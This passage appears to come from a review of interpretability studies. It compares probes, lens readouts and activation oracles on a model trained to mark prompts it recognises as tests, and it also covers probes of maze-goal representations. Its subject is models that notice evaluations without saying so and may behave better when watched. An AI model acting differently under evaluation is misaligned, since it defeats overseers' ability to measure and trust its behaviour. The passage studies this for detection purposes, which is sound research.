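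The two labels are still related, because a model whose goal is to the right will often move right. The goal also stays on the same side throughout one piece of reasoning, so thousands of positions provide far fewer independent tests. Qwen had only 40 test cases, and the goal was on the left in nine of them.

A third set of labels failed. The researchers gave a probe an activation along with the row $r$ and column $c$ of a square, and trained it to predict what the square contained. Linear probes scored between 23% and 30%, and nonlinear ones at most 47%, where guessing would give 25%. For the linear probe, the design made success very unlikely. Its score for each type of content $k$ is

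$$\text{score}_k = w_k \cdot h + u_k \cdot (r, c) + b_k,$$

so a change in the activation shifts the score by the same amount for every square. The probe can't use the activation to work out that one square is a wall and its neighbour is open. The low accuracy therefore says little about whether the model represents the grid. Arghal and colleagues did recover a rough map from GPT-OSS-20B with nonlinear probes, although they read the activations just before and just after the reasoning. They also found that reasoning shifted the representations away from the layout and towards the next move, which may be another reason why the grid was hard to read in between.

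Dimofte and colleagues describe their study as work in progress, with one environment, two models and only one signal they could decode well. They do not claim that the models use the information the probes find.

### A model that marks the tests it recognises

The position of a goal is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use. Developers often look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests more often than Opus 4.5 when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%), but mentioned the possibility unprompted less often (2.3% against 11.0%).

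Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* as a reason for building a model whose recognition of tests they could observe another way. They trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol "§" in its answer when it takes a prompt to be a test, while rarely mentioning tests in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the symbol labels each prompt, so the researchers can check whether an interpretability method predicts it from earlier activations.

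How often the marker appears does depend on what the model is told. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers. This rose to 94.3% when the model was told in its instructions that it was being evaluated. When the model was told that it was not, the marker appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset.

Without such a statement, the marker mostly follows the format of the question, appearing in 99.7% of answers to a multiple-choice exam. Donnelly and colleagues also compared it with remarks the original model had made about the same prompts. Where the original model had said that a question looked like a test item, the marker appeared 72.4% of the time, compared with 16.5% elsewhere. Where the original model had suspected that the user was trying to test it, the marker appeared only 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% elsewhere. The marker is therefore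 closer in meaning to "this looks like an exam question" than to "somebody is checking how I behave", although both could count as recognising a test.

### How well each method predicted the marker

Donnelly and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in earlier comparisons. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) uses the standard definition, which is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one:

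$$\text{AUC} = P(S_+ > S_-).$$

Suppose two answers with the marker have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it have scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair an answer that has the marker with one that doesn't, and the answer with the marker scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC needs no threshold and doesn't depend on how common the marker is.

They tested three kinds of method at 11 points in the prompt, reasoning and answer, always before the marker appeared:

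- **Ten linear probes.** Four were differences between average activations for prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. The other six learned from sentences in which the original model had remarked on being tested.
- **22 lens readouts.** Each used the probability that the Jacobian lens gave to words such as "evaluation" or "benchmark", in some cases after subtracting the probability of words such as "deployment" or "customer".
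- **Activation oracles.** An oracle had to say whether the model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. The researchers compared 18 versions of this readout, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the layer.

All three methods did best at the last token before the model's reasoning. For each method, the table shows the version with the highest median AUC at that token. WildChat contains real conversations with users, and BBH contains reasoning problems. EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain requests with hints that they may be tests.

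| Dataset | Best linear probe | Best lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

None of these methods is reliable. All three were close to guessing on Triggers. The table also overstates their performance, because it shows the best of many candidates. At the same position, half of the ten probes had a median AUC below 0.55. Donnelly and colleagues also tested 12 neutral directions. The 95th percentile of those directions' scores was 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. The lens readout's 0.717 was higher still, but it was the best of 22 candidates, and the neutral directions were a control for the probes, not the lens.

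The BBH scores need particular caution because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", predicts the marker on its own with an AUC of 0.973. Later activations can carry traces of that word, so a method could score well without detecting anything about tests. One of the probes reached 0.931 on BBH but only 0.477 on WildChat. Without BBH, the medians of the winning versions fall to 0.527 for the probe and 0.562 for the oracle, while the lens readout stays at 0.657. The lens then has a modest lead on three datasets, which is too little evidence to rank the methods in general.

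The oracle seems to have added little to what the original model could do with the same activations. With the oracle's extra training switched off, the best of the 18 readouts had a median AUC of 0.580, against 0.632 for the trained oracle. The form of the question probably wasn't the main problem. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp found in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) that oracles identified a model's secret word more accurately when researchers scored a list of possible answers than when the oracle wrote freely, but Donnelly and colleagues had already limited the oracle's best readout to two answers.

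### A poor predictor that changes the marker

The probe that scored 0.931 on BBH came from 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". Its median AUC over the four datasets was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. But when Donnelly and colleagues added different directions to the model's activations, this probe's direction had the largest effect on how often the marker appeared. On WildChat, pushing the activations towards "evaluation" raised the marker rate from 14.8% to 37.5%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to 0.9%.

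This is the reverse of BERT's phrase boundaries, which a probe could read but the model didn't seem to need. Here, a direction affects the output but can't predict it on ordinary prompts. One possible explanation is that the direction represents an explicit statement about who the model is talking to. Adding that information changes the output, but most prompts contain no such statement, and the marker depends on the question's format instead. The edits also covered six layers, while the probe read only one. A researcher who discarded this direction because of its low AUC would have missed a useful way to influence the model.

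### What limits both comparisons

The two studies tested probes in quite different ways. Dimofte and colleagues trained their probes on the same model, task and labels that they tested them on. Donnelly and colleagues trained theirs on the original Qwen model, then applied them to the version with the marker, so that no method could learn what "§" meant. This is closer to the situation of an auditor who has no labels for a hidden state, but the later training may have moved or changed the relevant directions. The probes' scores of 80% in one study and near chance in the other therefore don't show that directions are easier to read than recognition of a test.

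Bersia and Gaintseva's experiments with secret words show that using the original model isn't always a disadvantage. But their models had the same secret in every conversation, while whether a model recognizes a test varies from prompt to prompt.

The state may also be absent when a method looks for it. The label records whether the marker appears anywhere in the answer, and the model might recognise a test only halfway through its reasoning. Suppose that, at the point of reading, the model has recognised the test in a share $\alpha$ of the cases that later get a marker. A perfect detector ranks these above all the cases without a marker, and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is

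$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.4$, the AUC is 0.70. An AUC of about 0.7 could therefore come from an excellent detector when the state is often not yet present, or from a poor detector when the state is always present.

The scores mostly got worse as the reasoning went on, whereas they should have improved if late recognition were the main problem. The best probe's median fell from 0.661 just before the reasoning to 0.516 a quarter of the way through. However, each reading within the reasoning used a single token at a fixed point, which could easily miss the part about whether the model is being tested. A natural next experiment would be to choose positions by the loudness of test-related words, as Dimofte and colleagues did for directions.

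Chance may also limit the scores. Just before the reasoning, the activation depends only on the prompt, so it is the same every time the model answers that prompt. Donnelly and colleagues ran 200 prompts from EvalAwareBench eight times, and the share of answers with a marker had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points across runs. If every prompt had the same 11.9% chance of producing a marker, we would expect about 2.3 points. The two figures are close, which suggests that the marker is partly random for many of these prompts, although eight runs give only a rough estimate. If so, no method could predict the marker perfectly from that position. On BBH, the variation was much smaller than chance would produce (1.1 points against 3.4), so the prompt mostly determines whether a marker appears.

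A single specially trained model is also a narrow basis for judging a method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used several training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 16.3% when the model had learned it by imitating another model's answers. Results for the two lenses and for steering also depended heavily on the training, and no training method consistently made the quirk easiest to identify. Donnelly and colleagues' model could therefore be unusually hard or easy to interpret with any of the methods they compared.

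Lenses and oracles can read a property from an activation without labels for it, but researchers still need labels to check whether the reading is right. In the grid, they could check it against the position of the goal. For test recognition, Donnelly and colleagues had to train a model to supply the labels, which turned out to track the format of a question better than any suspicion about the person asking.
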